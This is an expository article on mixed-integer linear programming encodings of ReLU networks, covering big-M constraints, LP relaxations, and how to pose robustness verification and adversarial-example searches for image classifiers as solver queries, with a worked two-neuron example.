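# Mixed-integer linear programming encodings of ReLU networks for robustness verification and adversarial search

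## ReLU networks, adversarial examples and mixed-integer programs

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden neurons each compute a weighted sum z of their inputs and output max(0, z), a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The graph of this function consists of two straight pieces, so a trained ReLU network can be written exactly as linear equations and inequalities, some of whose variables can only be 0 or 1. Questions about the network, such as whether any slight change to a given photograph would alter its label, then become mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), optimisation problems for which general-purpose solvers exist. A solver that runs to the end either finds an input that violates the stated property or proves that none exists.

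*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) dates the first efforts to prove properties of neural networks to the early 2000s, mostly in aviation. Interest grew about a decade later, when researchers found that small, targeted changes to the input fool image classifiers unusually easily. Around 2017, a handful of papers proposed using MILP solvers to produce proofs. One of them was *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), and recent surveys still use its formulation as the baseline.

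### Layers, scores and the margin

A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, with no loops. Each neuron multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias to get its pre-activation, z. A hidden neuron then outputs its activation, a = max(0, z). The neuron is active when that output is positive and inactive when it is zero. Training chooses the weights and biases. Verification then treats them as constants, so the only unknown is the input.

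This description also covers convolutional and residual networks. A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image classifiers, is an ordinary layer in which many weights are zero and others repeat. The shortcut connections of residual networks are linear too, and so is batch normalisation after training, as Tjeng and colleagues point out.

The last layer of a classifier normally has no ReLU. It outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many classifiers also convert the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which is not piecewise linear. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so a verifier can leave it out and compare the raw scores.

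The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a competing class. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the network classifies the input correctly if all nine are positive. A negative margin means a misclassification. A margin of exactly zero is a tie, which sources treat differently. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), assign a tie to the lowest-numbered class. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a network robust only if every competing class scores strictly lower than the correct one, so a tie counts as a failure. Tjeng and colleagues have their solver search for a competing class that scores strictly higher, so a tie does not count as a failure. Ties hardly ever matter in practice, but a proof needs a rule for them.

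A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is large enough to show most of what follows:

- z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, and a1 = max(0, z1)
- z2 = x1 − x2, and a2 = max(0, z2)
- score of the correct class = 0.5
- score of the competing class = a1 + a2

The correct class has a constant score of 0.5, produced by an output neuron with zero weights and a bias of 0.5. No real classifier would do this, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The margin is 0.5 − a1 − a2. The inputs x1 and x2 can represent the brightness of two pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting input is (0.5, 0.5), and a second input, (0.8, 0.5), differs only in the first pixel.

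| Input (x1, x2) | z1 | z2 | a1 | a2 | Competitor's score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The network classifies the starting input correctly, with a comfortable margin. Raising x1 by 0.3 activates both neurons, and the competing class then scores higher.

### Adversarial examples and the box of allowed changes

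An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that has been changed within allowed limits so that the network misclassifies it. Huchette and colleagues made one from a photograph that the image classifier MobileNetV2 labelled a Siberian husky before a small targeted change and a wallaby after it. They also describe an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues in which a few carefully placed black and white stickers led road-sign classifiers to misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

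A proof of robustness needs a definition of which perturbations are "allowed". The usual definition fixes a perturbation radius ε and lets each input coordinate move by at most ε, independently of the others. Mathematicians call this set an l∞ ball, although its shape is a box. If x is the original input and x′ the perturbed one, two inequalities define the box for each coordinate i, x_i − ε ≤ x′_i ≤ x_i + ε. These inequalities are linear, which is a large part of why people who work with MILPs like this definition. Perturbed inputs must also be valid, so for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, each x′_i must lie between 0 and 1.

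A network is robust at x for a given ε if the box contains no adversarial example. This definition is precise and makes robustness a yes-or-no question, but whether it captures what people mean by "a small change" is debatable. For instance, people would barely notice a one-pixel shift of a whole image, yet the shifted image can fall far outside the box.

Trying out inputs cannot settle that question. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so its box has 2^784 corners. Even checking every corner could miss the smallest margin, which need not be at a corner.

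### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The standard way to look for adversarial examples is to follow gradients. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and the gradient is how fast the loss changes with each input coordinate. Projected gradient descent (PGD) computes the gradient at the current input, takes a small step that should increase the loss, moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step.

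When such an attack succeeds, anyone can check the result by running the network on the input it found and looking at the label. We learn much less from a failed attack, because it follows only one path from one starting point with one step size. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, therefore treat the search for violations (auditing) and the proof that there are none (verification) as separate tasks.

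PGD can fail even on the two-neuron network. At the starting input (0.5, 0.5), both pre-activations are exactly zero, where the ReLU has no derivative. PyTorch and TensorFlow both set the derivative there to 0, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021). The gradient at the starting input is therefore zero for any loss the attack uses, and PGD does not move. With ε = 0.3, it would find no adversarial example even after a thousand steps, although (0.8, 0.5) lies in the box and has a margin of −0.1.

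A common remedy is to start from a random point in the box, which helps here but not always. The lines z1 = 0 and z2 = 0 are the two diagonals of the box. In the quarter to the left of the centre, both neurons are inactive, the margin is 0.5 everywhere, and the gradient is again zero. One random start in four lands there and gets stuck.

The gradient at the starting input is exactly zero only because of how the example was constructed, but tiny gradients also occur in practice. If a network classifies an input very confidently, the loss is close to zero and nearly flat around it. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a gradient size of 0.0339 for inputs on which the single-step attack failed, against 2.0686 for those on which it succeeded. For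 one input with zero loss, gradients from a different attack led to an adversarial example, so the input was not robust.

Some attacks fail because of programming faults. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that many widely used attacks return the last point on their path even when that point is not adversarial and an earlier one was. A defence can also make gradients useless without making the network more robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this in seven of the nine defences they examined in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Better attacks reduce all of these problems, but failing to find an adversarial example still does not prove that none exists.

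### Linear programs, integer variables and verifiers

A linear program (LP) is the problem of choosing values for real variables to maximise or minimise a weighted sum of them, subject to constraints that are linear equations or inequalities. One example is to maximise x + y subject to x + 2y ≤ 4, 3x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The best choice is x = 1.6 and y = 1.2, for a total of 2.8. Any assignment that satisfies all the constraints is feasible, and a program with no feasible assignment is infeasible. Sometimes there is nothing to maximise or minimise, and the task is only to determine whether a feasible assignment exists. Some algorithms solve every linear program in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

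A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be integers. If x has to be an integer in the example, the solution changes to x = 1 and y = 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Rounding the earlier solution would have given x = 2, which forces y down to 0 and reduces the total to 2. Because rounding can miss the best solution, solvers have to search for the right integer values, and MILPs are much harder than linear programs in the worst case.

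Dropping the integer requirement gives the LP relaxation. In the example its value is 2.8, so no permitted choice can exceed that total, although none reaches it. Solvers depend heavily on such bounds, which take little compute to find. In a network encoding, the integer variables are indicators, written δ, that equal 0 when a neuron is inactive and 1 when it is active. The relaxation lets each δ take any value from 0 to 1.

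MILPs are hard to solve in the worst case, but MILP solvers are still useful. Vidal and Ferry cite measurements in which the best solvers became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s to the present, through both better algorithms and better hardware.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. Useful incomplete verifiers work with a simplified set of outputs that contains everything the network can produce and usually more. If this larger set contains no misclassification, the property holds. Otherwise the query stays open, because the verifier cannot determine whether the network can produce the misclassification.

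MILP verification is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but rounding in real solvers can break these guarantees. Completeness also assumes that the solver has enough time to finish. Tjeng and colleagues note that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some queries unanswered, although the user can get more answers by raising the limit.

### One linear problem for each activation pattern

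All the difficulty in searching the box for an input with a bad output comes from the ReLUs. Bollig shows that if every neuron output its pre-activation, the search would be a single linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

With ReLUs, each neuron has two possible states, and both are linear:

- inactive: z ≤ 0 and a = 0
- active: z ≥ 0 and a = z

The two descriptions overlap at z = 0, harmlessly, because both give a = 0 there. Now suppose someone fixes the state of every neuron in advance. For each layer, let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. If the layer has weight matrix W and bias vector b, its output is D(Wa + b), where a is the output of the layer before. With two hidden layers the result is

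D2(W2 D1(W1 x + b1) + b2) = (D2 W2 D1 W1)x + (D2 W2 D1 b1 + D2 b2),

which is one constant matrix times x plus one constant vector. Further layers only lengthen the products. The inputs that produce the chosen pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a region with flat sides, and inside that region the entire network is a linear function plus a constant. Finding the smallest margin for one pattern is therefore a linear program.

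The amount of computation grows with the number of activation patterns, but not every neuron adds to that number. Suppose l and u are bounds on a neuron's pre-activation z, so that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable and has only one state to consider. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable and the bounds allow both states. With k unstable neurons there are at most 2^k patterns, each requiring one linear program. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 programs, and a hundred give up to about 1.3 × 10^30, far too many to solve one at a time.

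The true count is often smaller because some patterns match no input. In their survey, Huchette and colleagues give an example with two inputs and three neurons in a single layer. Each neuron switches state along a line in the plane, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight patterns matches no input. But adding layers can make the count grow exponentially. They also construct a network with one input and four neurons per layer whose output has 4^L straight pieces after L layers, or more than a million after ten.

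In the two-neuron network, take ε = 0.2 around the starting input, so that x1 and x2 both range from 0.3 to 0.7. At (0.3, 0.3) z1 is −0.4 and at (0.7, 0.7) it is 0.4, so the first neuron is unstable. The second is unstable too, as (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) show in the same way. That leaves four patterns, and none of them is empty:

| Active neurons | Inputs with this pattern | Margin |
|---|---|---|
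| neither | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0.5 |
| first only | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 1.5 − x1 − x2 |
| second only | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | 0.5 − x1 + x2 |
| both | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 and x1 ≥ x2 | 1.5 − 2·x1 |

Solving four small linear programs, one for each row of the table, would determine whether the network misclassifies any input in this box. The adversarial example at (0.8, 0.5) does not settle this, because 0.8 is outside the permitted range for x1, and neither does PGD started from the centre, because it never moves. A MILP combines the four programs into a single problem, with one indicator δ for each neuron, and the solver determines which cases it has to examine.

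## Encoding a ReLU with a binary variable and big-M constraints

The equation a = max(0, z) is not linear, but it implies two linear inequalities, a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, which bound a from below. The upper bound is harder to write because it depends on the neuron's state. An inactive neuron needs a ≤ 0 and an active one needs a ≤ z, but imposing both at once would force z = 0.

The big-M method, a standard technique in mixed-integer programming, makes each upper limit conditional by adding a large constant M that the indicator δ can cancel. The limit for an inactive neuron becomes a ≤ Mδ. With δ = 0 this reads a ≤ 0. With δ = 1 it reads a ≤ M, which excludes nothing as long as M is at least as large as every value a can take, so M = u is enough for an unstable neuron. The limit for an active neuron becomes a ≤ z + M(1 − δ). With δ = 1 this reads a ≤ z. With δ = 0 the activation is 0 and the inequality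 reads 0 ≤ z + M, which holds for every possible z if M = −l. The complete encoding of one unstable neuron is therefore

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

where δ is 0 or 1.

### Why the encoding is exact

Suppose that some numbers z, a and δ satisfy all four inequalities. There are two cases:

- δ = 0. The inequality a ≤ uδ becomes a ≤ 0, and together with a ≥ 0 it forces a = 0. Then a ≥ z gives z ≤ 0, so the neuron really is inactive. The last inequality only repeats that z ≥ l.
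- δ = 1. The last inequality becomes a ≤ z, and together with a ≥ z it forces a = z. Then a ≥ 0 gives z ≥ 0, so the neuron really is active. The inequality a ≤ uδ only repeats that z ≤ u.

In both cases a = max(0, z). For the converse, take any z between l and u and set a = max(0, z). If z is negative, δ = 0 satisfies all four inequalities, and if z is positive, δ = 1 does. Gokavarapu (2025) proves both directions this way in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*. A verifier needs both directions because without the first, a solver could return counterexamples that the network does not produce, and without the second, it could miss real ones and report a false proof.

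At z = 0, both values of δ work, and both give a = 0. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, describe this as the only freedom left in the model once the input is fixed. In the two-neuron network, both pre-activations are zero at the starting input (0.5, 0.5), so all four settings of the two indicators describe the same computation. In the appendix to *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) use a lemma stating that the indicator equals 1 exactly when z ≥ 0. This fails at z = 0, where the indicator can also be 0, but their encoding is still correct because the activation is the same either way.

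### Invalid bounds remove real behaviour

The proof assumes that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the box. If a bound is wrong, the encoding excludes inputs for which z falls outside [l, u].

Suppose someone computes bounds for the two-neuron network at ε = 0.1, where both pre-activations range from −0.2 to 0.2, then enlarges the box to ε = 0.3 without recomputing the bounds. The inequalities a ≥ z and a ≤ 0.2δ imply z ≤ 0.2. The adversarial example (0.8, 0.5) has z1 = z2 = 0.3, so it is infeasible. The solver computes a maximum of 0.4 for a1 + a2 and a smallest margin of 0.1, and wrongly certifies the network as robust.

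Such a mistake can also go unnoticed. If the old bounds had come from ε = 0.2, where the range is −0.4 to 0.4, the encoding would still have excluded inputs such as (0.8, 0.8), but it would have kept (0.8, 0.5) and given the right answer.

Bounds that are too wide are always safe in exact arithmetic, which is why some early papers specify only that M be very large. A single constant M has to be at least as large as both u and −l. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses one M for both upper limits and requires only that it exceed the largest input to the ReLU. For a neuron whose pre-activation z ranges from −3 to 1, M = 2 meets that requirement but excludes every input with z below −2.

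### From one neuron to a whole network

To encode a network, one writes an equation for each pre-activation, adds the four inequalities for each hidden neuron, and lets the activations of one layer appear in the equations of the next. The output scores need only equations. The limits of the input box and the property in question complete the program. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.2, both neurons have l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, and the program is to minimise 0.5 − a1 − a2 subject to

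- 0.3 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.7 and 0.3 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7
- z1 = x1 + x2 − 1 and z2 = x1 − x2
- a1 ≥ 0, a1 ≥ z1, a1 ≤ 0.4·δ1, a1 ≤ z1 + 0.4(1 − δ1)
- a2 ≥ 0, a2 ≥ z2, a2 ≤ 0.4·δ2, a2 ≤ z2 + 0.4(1 − δ2)
- δ1 and δ2 each 0 or 1

The encoding of a network with n inputs, N hidden neurons and m output scores has n + 2N + m real variables, N indicators, N + m equations and 4N inequalities, plus the 2n bounds of the input box. For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 200 neurons and ten scores, that gives 1,594 real variables, 400 indicators, 410 equations and 1,600 inequalities. The equations contain every weight of the network, 198,800 in this example. The number of variables and constraints grows only linearly with the number of neurons, even though the number of activation patterns they represent can grow exponentially.

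Until the property is added, the program always has a solution. Fischetti and Jo point out that any input in the box extends to a feasible assignment, which can be found by running the network and reading off the activations, so a gradient-based search can supply a starting solution for the solver to improve. In many other programs with big-M constraints, even a first feasible solution is hard to find. Fixing the indicators first may leave no feasible solution, because some activation patterns match no input.

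Stable neurons need no indicator. If l ≥ 0, the equation a = z replaces the four inequalities, and if u ≤ 0, the equation a = 0 replaces them. Huchette and colleagues explain that a stable neuron can also be removed altogether, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the next layer and the next layer's weights can absorb an active one.

This simplification often makes the program manageable. Tjeng and colleagues counted unstable neurons in digit classifiers at ε = 0.1. In a network with two layers of 200 neurons, an average of 55 of the 400 were possibly unstable. In a convolutional network with 48,064 ReLUs, the average was only 312. The count also depends heavily on training. Of two networks with the same 4,804-neuron architecture, the one trained to minimize a provable bound on its worst-case loss averaged 121 unstable neurons, while the one trained on adversarial examples found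 by PGD averaged 546. All of these networks were trained for robustness in some way, so the counts are weak evidence about networks that were not.

### Max pooling and layers that are already linear

Many image classifiers contain max-pooling layers, which replace a small group of values by the largest of them. Write p = max(v1, …, vk), with bounds l_i ≤ v_i ≤ u_i. Tjeng and colleagues give each candidate its own indicator δ_i and require

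- p ≥ v_i for every i
- p ≤ v_i + (1 − δ_i)(U_i − l_i) for every i, where U_i is the largest upper bound among the other candidates
- δ_1 + … + δ_k = 1

Exactly one indicator equals 1. For that candidate, the upper limit is p ≤ v_i, so p equals v_i, and the inequalities p ≥ v_j ensure that no other candidate is larger. For every other candidate, the limit is at least U_i because v_i ≥ l_i. This limit has no effect, because the maximum is attained by a different candidate and so cannot exceed U_i.

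Bounds can also eliminate candidates for the maximum in advance. Suppose v1 lies between 0 and 1, v2 between 0.3 and 0.8, and v3 between 0 and 0.2. The maximum is at least 0.3, so v3 can never be the maximum and drops out. The remaining upper limits are p ≤ v1 + 0.8(1 − δ_1) and p ≤ v2 + 0.7(1 − δ_2).

The ReLU is the special case of this encoding in which the two candidates are 0 and z. The upper limits become p ≤ uδ and p ≤ z − l(1 − δ), where δ is the indicator of z. Cheng and colleagues instead build a maximum of four values from maximums of two.

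The other common layers need no indicators. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling only compute weighted sums, so each output takes one linear equation. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean, divides by a standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result. The mean and standard deviation depend on the current batch of examples during training, but they are constants at evaluation time, so the layer then only multiplies by one constant and adds another.

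Grimstad and Andersson (2019), in *ReLU networks as surrogate models in mixed-integer linear programs*, note that a MILP can represent smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid only approximately, using piecewise-linear functions, whereas the ReLU encoding is exact. For an arctangent activation, Cheng and colleagues used a quadratic approximation with an error below 0.0038, but the resulting quadratic constraints put the problem in a harder class.

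### Splitting z into a positive and a negative part

Fischetti and Jo start from a different equation, z = a − s, where a ≥ 0 is the positive part of z and s ≥ 0 is the size of its negative part. If z = 0.3, then a = 0.3 and s = 0, and if z = −0.3, then a = 0 and s = 0.3.

The equation alone does not determine a and s, because adding the same amount to both leaves their difference unchanged. For example, a = 0.5 and s = 0.2 also give z = 0.3. At least one of the two must be zero. The constraint a·s = 0 would express this, but it is not linear. Minimising a + s would remove the excess in many problems, but here it would also favour inputs with small pre-activations, which would change the problem being solved.

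Fischetti and Jo use indicator constraints instead. These are "if–then" rules that modern solvers accept directly:

- if δ = 1, then s ≤ 0
- if δ = 0, then a ≤ 0

In their paper, the two values of the binary variable have the opposite meaning. The solver either enforces such rules during its search or converts them to a ≤ uδ and s ≤ −l(1 − δ), using bounds it computes itself. Substituting s = a − z turns s ≤ −l(1 − δ) into a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) and s ≥ 0 into a ≥ z, so the constraints are the same four inequalities as before. Grimstad and Andersson also use the split form, but write the bounds explicitly.

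Indicator constraints are convenient because the user does not have to supply any constants, but the constants still matter. Fischetti and Jo found that the bounds solvers derive automatically are rather inaccurate, and they got much better results by computing their own. Grimstad and Andersson likewise warn that formulations without explicit constants tend to be very hard to solve.

### Who introduced which version

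In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) describe the use of binary variables to encode piecewise linear functions as standard and refer to optimisation textbooks. Several papers published within about eight months of each other applied the technique to whole ReLU networks.

Cheng and colleagues came first, in May 2017, and Lomuscio and Maganti followed in June with *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*. Lomuscio and Maganti acknowledged earlier informal encodings of single neurons, but stated theirs for whole layers and proved that a given set of outputs is reachable exactly when the program is feasible. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* names these two papers as the probable origin of the approach. Dutta and colleagues posted their encoding in September, and Fischetti and Jo posted theirs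 in December. By then Fischetti and Jo knew of a similar model, which other researchers had used to count the linear pieces of a network, and wrote that they could not claim theirs was new. These last two papers appeared in print in 2018, so they are cited with either year.

| Work | Constants | Meaning of the binary variable | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | one M per neuron, derived from bounds | 1 = active | largest perturbation a classifier tolerates |
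| Lomuscio and Maganti | one "sufficiently large" M | 1 = inactive | whether a network can produce given outputs |
| Dutta and colleagues | one very large M | 1 = inactive | range of a network's output |
| Tjeng and colleagues | separate l and u | 1 = active | robustness of image classifiers |
| Fischetti and Jo | separate, through indicator constraints | 1 = inactive | adversarial examples and inputs that excite a neuron |

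Cheng and colleagues also list two redundant inequalities for each neuron. The inequality z ≤ Mδ follows from a ≥ z and a ≤ Mδ, and z ≥ −M(1 − δ) follows from a ≥ 0 and a ≤ z + M(1 − δ).

All five versions describe the same network when δ must be 0 or 1. They differ when a solver lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, as it does to compute the bounds that guide its search.

### The triangle relaxation

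In the LP relaxation δ can take any value from 0 to 1, and a neuron can be, so to speak, three-quarters active. To see which pairs of z and a this permits, eliminate δ from the two upper limits. For an unstable neuron:

1. The inequality a ≤ uδ gives δ ≥ a/u.
2. The inequality a ≤ z − l(1 − δ) is the same as a ≤ z − l + lδ. Since l is negative, the right-hand side is largest when δ is as small as possible, so a ≤ z − l + l·a/u.
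3. Collecting the terms in a gives a(u − l)/u ≤ z − l, or a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side of the final inequality is a line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). Gokavarapu also proves the converse, that every point of the triangle satisfies the relaxed constraints with δ = a/u, so the relaxation allows exactly this triangle. Tjeng and colleagues note that the same relaxation appears in a 2017 verification paper by Ehlers.

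The two lower sides of the triangle are the graph of the ReLU, and the points above them are error introduced by the relaxation. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true activation is 0 but the relaxation allows values up to −ul/(u − l). The relaxation also allows a positive output when the pre-activation is negative. Raising l or lowering u shrinks the triangle, and the error disappears once the neuron is stable.

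If l and u are all that is known about z, no linear inequalities in z and a alone can be tighter than the triangle, because it is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between those bounds. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. But z is a weighted sum of several inputs, and inequalities that use those inputs individually can be tighter.

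### Separate bounds or one constant M

Replacing both −l and u with a single constant M can make the relaxation looser than the triangle, because the upper limit becomes a ≤ (z + M)/2. For a neuron with l = −0.1 and u = 2, the smallest valid choice is M = 2. At z = 0 the relaxation then permits an activation of 1, whereas separate bounds permit only about 0.095. The same problem affects stable neurons. If z lies between 1 and 3, the activation always equals z, but an encoding with M = 3 that keeps the indicator allows a = 2 at z = 1.

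Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect by replacing l and u in their own verifier with −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u for each neuron. On a convolutional digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and ε = 0.1, the mean time per image rose from 3.52 seconds to 4,598 seconds, and 3% of the images reached the time limit, compared with none before. Solving the final MILP took 133 of those seconds, up from 0.08, and nearly all the remaining time went into computing bounds. A loose constraint in one layer loosens the bounds in the next, which probably explains much of that increase. The 1,300-fold slowdown comes from one network and one way of computing bounds, so it is not a general estimate of the slowdown from symmetric constants.

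Smaller constants can speed up a query or slow it down. Cheng and colleagues compared M = 10,000 for every neuron with constants derived from bounds. With the derived constants, one digit query fell from 478 to 187 seconds, and another finished in 261 seconds instead of exceeding an hour. But a third slowed from 517 to 764 seconds, and several others also took longer. A tighter formulation can slow the search by changing the choices a solver makes along the way. Tighter constants are still the better default because they never enlarge the relaxation, and very large constants cause numerical problems in solvers.

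### A robust input that the relaxation cannot certify

In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.2, the true maximum of a1 + a2 is 0.4. When both neurons are active, the sum is z1 + z2 = 2·x1 − 1, which reaches 0.4 at x1 = 0.7. When only one is active, the sum is at most u = 0.4. The smallest margin is therefore 0.1, so the starting input is robust, and the MILP gives this result.

The relaxation does not. Because l = −0.4 and u = 0.4, the triangle bounds are a1 ≤ (z1 + 0.4)/2 and a2 ≤ (z2 + 0.4)/2. Adding them gives

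a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2 + 0.8)/2 = x1 − 0.1,

which reaches 0.6 at x1 = 0.7. One solution that attains it is the input (0.7, 0.5) with both indicators at 0.75:

| | z1 | z2 | a1 | a2 | Sum a1 + a2 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network at (0.7, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The relaxation at (0.7, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

The negative margin means only that the relaxation cannot rule out an adversarial example, so a verifier that stopped here would have to return "unknown". Running the network on (0.7, 0.5) confirms that this point is not adversarial.

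For a general radius ε, the bounds are −2ε and 2ε, the true maximum of a1 + a2 is 2ε, and the relaxation gives a maximum of 3ε. The competing class wins only if a1 + a2 exceeds 0.5, so the network is robust for every ε below 1/4, but the relaxation alone proves this only for ε below 1/6.

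## Posing adversarial search and output properties as optimisation problems

The constraints of an encoded network describe everything it can compute on the permitted inputs. To pose a query, the user adds a condition on the outputs, an objective, or both. The inequalities for each neuron have the same form whether the query concerns images, aircraft or power grids.

### Searching one box for a misclassification

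The simplest query has no objective. Let s_c be the score of the correct class and s_j the score of a competing class j. The user fixes the perturbation bound ε, adds the limits of the input box and the condition s_j ≥ s_c, and the solver searches for an assignment that satisfies all the constraints. If it finds one, the input part of that assignment is an adversarial example, or a tie if s_j = s_c. If the program is infeasible, s_j is less than s_c everywhere in the box.

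The user can also leave out the condition and minimise the margin, s_c − s_j. A positive minimum proves that class j never outscores class c. If the minimum is negative, the solver also returns the input where class j beats class c by the most. For the two-neuron network at ε = 0.2, the feasibility query requires a1 + a2 ≥ 0.5 and is infeasible, while the minimisation returns a margin of 0.1. The minimum margin measures how close the network is to failing, but finding it exactly can take longer than a feasibility search, which can stop at the first adversarial example.

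The objective can be any weighted sum of the program's variables. Minimising and then maximising one output gives its exact range over the box, which is 0 to 0.4 for the competitor's score in the same example. Fischetti and Jo maximised the activations of individual hidden neurons in a small digit classifier to find the images that activate them most. Each problem took under a second to solve with tightened bounds. The resulting images were provably optimal but showed no recognisable pattern. A preliminary gradient-based search often found no image that activated the neuron at all.

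### Several competing classes

With ten classes, the direct approach is to solve nine programs, one for each competing class. The search can stop at the first counterexample, but proving robustness requires solving all nine.

One larger program can do the same job with an indicator δ_j for each competing class:

- s_j ≥ s_c − M_j(1 − δ_j) for every competing class j
- the indicators δ_j add up to 1

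Here M_j is an upper bound on s_c − s_j. The class whose indicator equals 1 must score at least as high as the correct class, and the inequalities for the other classes have no effect. Tjeng and colleagues instead encode the highest competing score with the constraints used for max pooling and compare it with s_c.

Bounds on the scores often rule out some labels, just as bounds on the inputs to max pooling rule out some of those inputs. For two digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs each, Tjeng and colleagues ruled out an average of 6.57 labels per image when the classifier was trained with a provable bound, but only 3.14 when it was trained with PGD examples.

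A targeted attack must produce one chosen class t, so it needs s_t ≥ s_j for every other class j. These inequalities must all hold together, so they require no extra indicators. If any class from a list of targets is acceptable, the problem again requires separate programs or extra indicators.

### Finding the nearest adversarial example

The minimum adversarial distortion is the distance from an input x to its nearest adversarial example x′. To compute it, the user constrains x′ to be misclassified and minimises its distance from x, so the query returns the radius instead of taking it as an input.

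For the l∞ distance, which is the largest change to any coordinate, one new variable t is enough:

- minimise t
- subject to t ≥ x′_i − x_i and t ≥ x_i − x′_i for every coordinate i

The two inequalities make t at least as large as every change, and minimisation pushes it down until it equals the largest one. The l1 distance is the sum of all the changes, so it needs one variable per coordinate:

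- minimise d_1 + … + d_n
- subject to d_i ≥ x′_i − x_i and d_i ≥ x_i − x′_i for every coordinate i

For a digit image this adds 784 real variables and 1,568 inequalities, but no indicators.

The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of (x′_i − x_i)². Minimising the squared distance finds the same nearest input and avoids the square root, but the objective is still quadratic, and no finite set of linear inequalities describes a round ball exactly. The problem is therefore a mixed-integer quadratic program, which needs a solver that accepts quadratic objectives. If the user fixes the l2 radius instead, the quadratic expression appears in a constraint rather than the objective.

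The two-neuron network has a minimum l∞ distortion of 0.25, so it is robust at every smaller l∞ radius. The input (0.75, 0.5) attains this minimum, with z1 = z2 = 0.25 and a score of 0.5 for both classes. Every other input with x1 = 0.75 and x2 from 0.25 to 0.75 gives the same tie, and is at the same l∞ distance because only the largest change counts. The minimum l1 and l2 distortions are also 0.25, but only (0.75, 0.5) attains them.

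### Ties and strict inequalities

The minimum distortion in this example is the distance to a tie at x1 = 0.75. The competing class strictly wins at x1 = 0.751, at 0.7501 and at values still closer to 0.75, but not at 0.75 itself, so there is no nearest input at which it strictly wins. For this reason, MILP solvers accept ≤, ≥ and =, but not < or >. The robustness condition of Tjeng and colleagues contains a strict inequality, which has to be replaced with a slightly different constraint before a solver can use it.

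The condition s_j ≥ s_c counts a tie as a failure and suits proofs. If the program is infeasible, the correct class is strictly ahead everywhere in the box, so the proof holds under any rule for ties. A feasible point, however, may be only a tie. For attacks, it is better to require s_j ≥ s_c + κ for a small positive κ, so that every point the solver finds is a clear misclassification. Infeasibility then no longer rules out misclassifications by a margin smaller than κ. With κ = 0.01, the minimum distortion in the example becomes 0.255.

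### Reading the solver's answer

A time limit affects the three kinds of query differently:

| Query | Solver finishes | Solver reaches the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any adversarial example within ε | A feasible point is a counterexample; infeasibility is a proof | The query stays open |
| Smallest margin within ε | A positive minimum is a proof; a negative one is a counterexample | A positive lower bound is still a proof, and a point with a negative margin is still a counterexample; otherwise the query stays open |
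| Minimum distortion | The exact distance, or a proof that no adversarial example exists up to the largest radius considered | The lower bound is a radius with no adversarial example inside it; the best point found gives an upper bound |

An optimisation query that runs out of time can still be useful, because the solver keeps the best point found so far and a bound on the optimum.

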